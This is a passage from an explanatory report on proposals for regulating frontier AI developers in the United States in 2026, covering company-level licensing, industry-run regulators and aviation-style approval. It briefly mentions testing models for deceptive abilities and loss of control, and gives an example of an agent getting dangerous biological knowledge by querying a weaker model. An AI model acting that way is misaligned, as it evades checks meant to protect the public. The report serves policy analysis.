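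Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, noted in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had similarly complained in June that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

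*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) explains that mandatory licensing would need statutory authority, which the June order does not invoke. The administration has instead relied on powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as controlling exports. Those powers let it act quickly, which could be valuable in an emergency, but developers cannot design models to meet a standard that is secret.

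### Proposals for a federal law

The leading developers have all proposed something more formal.

| Proposal | Who would examine the models | Could a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | The federal government | No |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | The developer and outside evaluators | Yes, in Anthropic's view, under a statute with a fair and transparent process |
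| Demis Hassabis's standards body, July 2026 | A new body funded by the industry | Eventually, once the review became compulsory |

The row on OpenAI follows *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a close reading of the company's blueprint. Testing that cannot block a release would still produce evidence, which officials could use to warn the public or defend government computers. But the company that wants to sell the model would decide whether to release it.

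Anthropic (2026) also proposes requiring developers to disclose risks and incidents continuously, and having governments invest in defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had supported all three state laws, but by June 2026 he thought the risks required more than transparency. He cited the FAA as an example to follow, arguing that the most advanced AI should have to go through technical testing, as aircraft do. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

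The tests on Amodei's list are closer to certifying an engine than an aircraft. None of them would show that a model is safe for a particular job, so the list includes nothing like the FAA's separate approval of the finished aircraft.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law that would regulate companies more closely. Developers would have to assess their risks, admit outside testers and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this rule, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). These rules, unlike a test before release, would apply while a model was still in the laboratory, where the July break-in began.

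The proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, for instance by making compliance too expensive for new competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had raised a related concern about Amodei's earlier essay. Karpf agrees that competition encourages recklessness, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

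Amodei has a stake in the outcome, which is a reason to examine the proposal's details but doesn't show that it is wrong. A rule that applied only to companies spending billions on AI would do little to keep out start-ups. The danger of regulatory capture is greater if the leading companies write the tests, or if the threshold is set just above their current models and applies to each rival that tries to catch up.

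Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for AI legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump could still veto what they pass.

### Rules for the company

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The suit concerns the company's conduct, so the court does not have to decide whether the model was a product or what its intended use was. However, a lawsuit can only come after the harm, and a single judgment would give other developers limited guidance.

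Ball, a policy analyst who has since worked for the White House and OpenAI, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose regulating companies in advance. Their proposed law would cover any company that spends more than a certain amount, such as $1 billion a year, on developing general-purpose AI. The company would have duties for everything risky it does, including training, internal use and security.

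They compare AI with finance. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails, so regulators supervise the bank. Widely used AI systems are more like the bank's products, because their safety depends on the developer continuing to watch for jailbreaks and other attacks.

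Some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to stop a spy from stealing the method for training powerful models, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models could also be dangerous only in combination. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a capable agent lacks dangerous biological knowledge, but a weaker model in the same company has it. Each might pass a test by itself, but the agent could still query the weaker model.

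Rules that apply to companies also avoid some arguments about what counts as a new model. A law that required a report for each new model would have to say whether fine-tuning an old model or giving it new tools makes it a new one. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the company reports at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found, and reports separately before a decision likely to increase those abilities substantially. Someone still has to judge which abilities are major, but renaming a model doesn't change what the company has to report.

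A company might try to stay below the $1 billion limit by splitting its spending between subsidiaries, such as two that spend $600 million each. Banking law already deals with this by treating companies under common control as one, and with so few developers near the limit, an attempt would be easy to spot.

The bigger weakness is that a dangerous model may come from a small company. The law would not cover a developer that spends $200 million a year, even if it published the weights of a model that could help novices make a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that, beyond investing heavily in society's defences, they have no very good answer for a world where such abilities are widespread. They still think the largest developers would need special rules, since new kinds of danger will probably appear at those companies first.

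SB 53 already partly targets companies. It covers developers that train a large model, and how heavy their duties are depends on their revenue. Some of those duties concern the company's governance and internal use of AI.

### An industry-run regulator

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, based the proposed standards body on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of offering a model in the US. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal.

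FINRA mainly supervises firms and the people who work for them. The body Hassabis proposes would borrow FINRA's structure but examine models, so it would not automatically cover a developer's internal tests or security.

An industry-funded body could pay for experts whom the government struggles to hire. But the Council on Foreign Relations compares this funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose products they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The Council would fund the writing of standards only with money from outside the industry, but let companies pay for shared testing equipment. It also says that a body with early access to every leading model would be an exceptionally attractive target for spies.

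*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would be a strong incentive to join, but it would also take away some injured people's chance of compensation, which is hard to justify unless the certificate reliably identifies careful developers.

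### What an approved company can show

European aviation has long approved companies as well as products. A company that wants a type certificate for an airliner must normally hold a design organisation approval from EASA. It has to show that it has qualified staff and clear responsibilities, that engineers who did not produce the compliance evidence check it, and that it monitors whether people follow its procedures. An approved company may classify design changes as minor or major and approve the minor ones itself.

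A company with this approval still needs a type certificate. Airbus, for example, is an approved design organisation, but each of its new designs still has to meet the safety standards and pass its tests. The approval only changes how much of the evidence EASA checks itself.

The FAA places similar trust in manufacturers by authorising some of their employees to carry out certification work on its behalf. The international panel that reviewed the 737 MAX found signs that Boeing employees in this role had been under undue pressure. An approved organisation can have the right procedures while its managers make them difficult to follow.

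Certificates for AI management systems involve much less scrutiny of the product. To certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor checks that it has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks and impacts of its AI systems, and corrects problems. The auditor samples records and usually returns every year. The international rules for such auditors, ISO/IEC 17021-1, forbid a certified company from putting the certification mark on a product, in case customers think somebody has approved the product itself.

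Suppose one new model in ten has a dangerous fault, and a developer's review catches nine in ten of these before release. One released model in 100 is then dangerous. An auditor might reasonably approve this developer, yet over 20 releases the chance that at least one is dangerous is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The auditor's approval of the review process would not tell an integrator which release it was.

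Approving the company helps with questions that a test of one model cannot answer. An auditor can check whether staff have the authority to stop a dangerous experiment, whether anyone investigates alerts, and whether the company could tell every integrator about a flaw found on a weekend. These checks remain useful when the model changes. An article in Fortune (2026) argues for regulation through safety management systems because nobody can test a model with tools that do not exist yet. It proposes replacing one-time certification with continuous evaluation in real use. This works best for harms that start small, because a company cannot wait for experience to show that a published model helps people make weapons.

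Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes both independent assurance that specific systems are safe and audits of each developer's general practices. Under a system modeled on EASA's, an approved developer could release small revisions on its own authority, while an outside body examined each new generation of models. The developer would decide which changes counted as small, so the regulator would have to check a sample of those changes.
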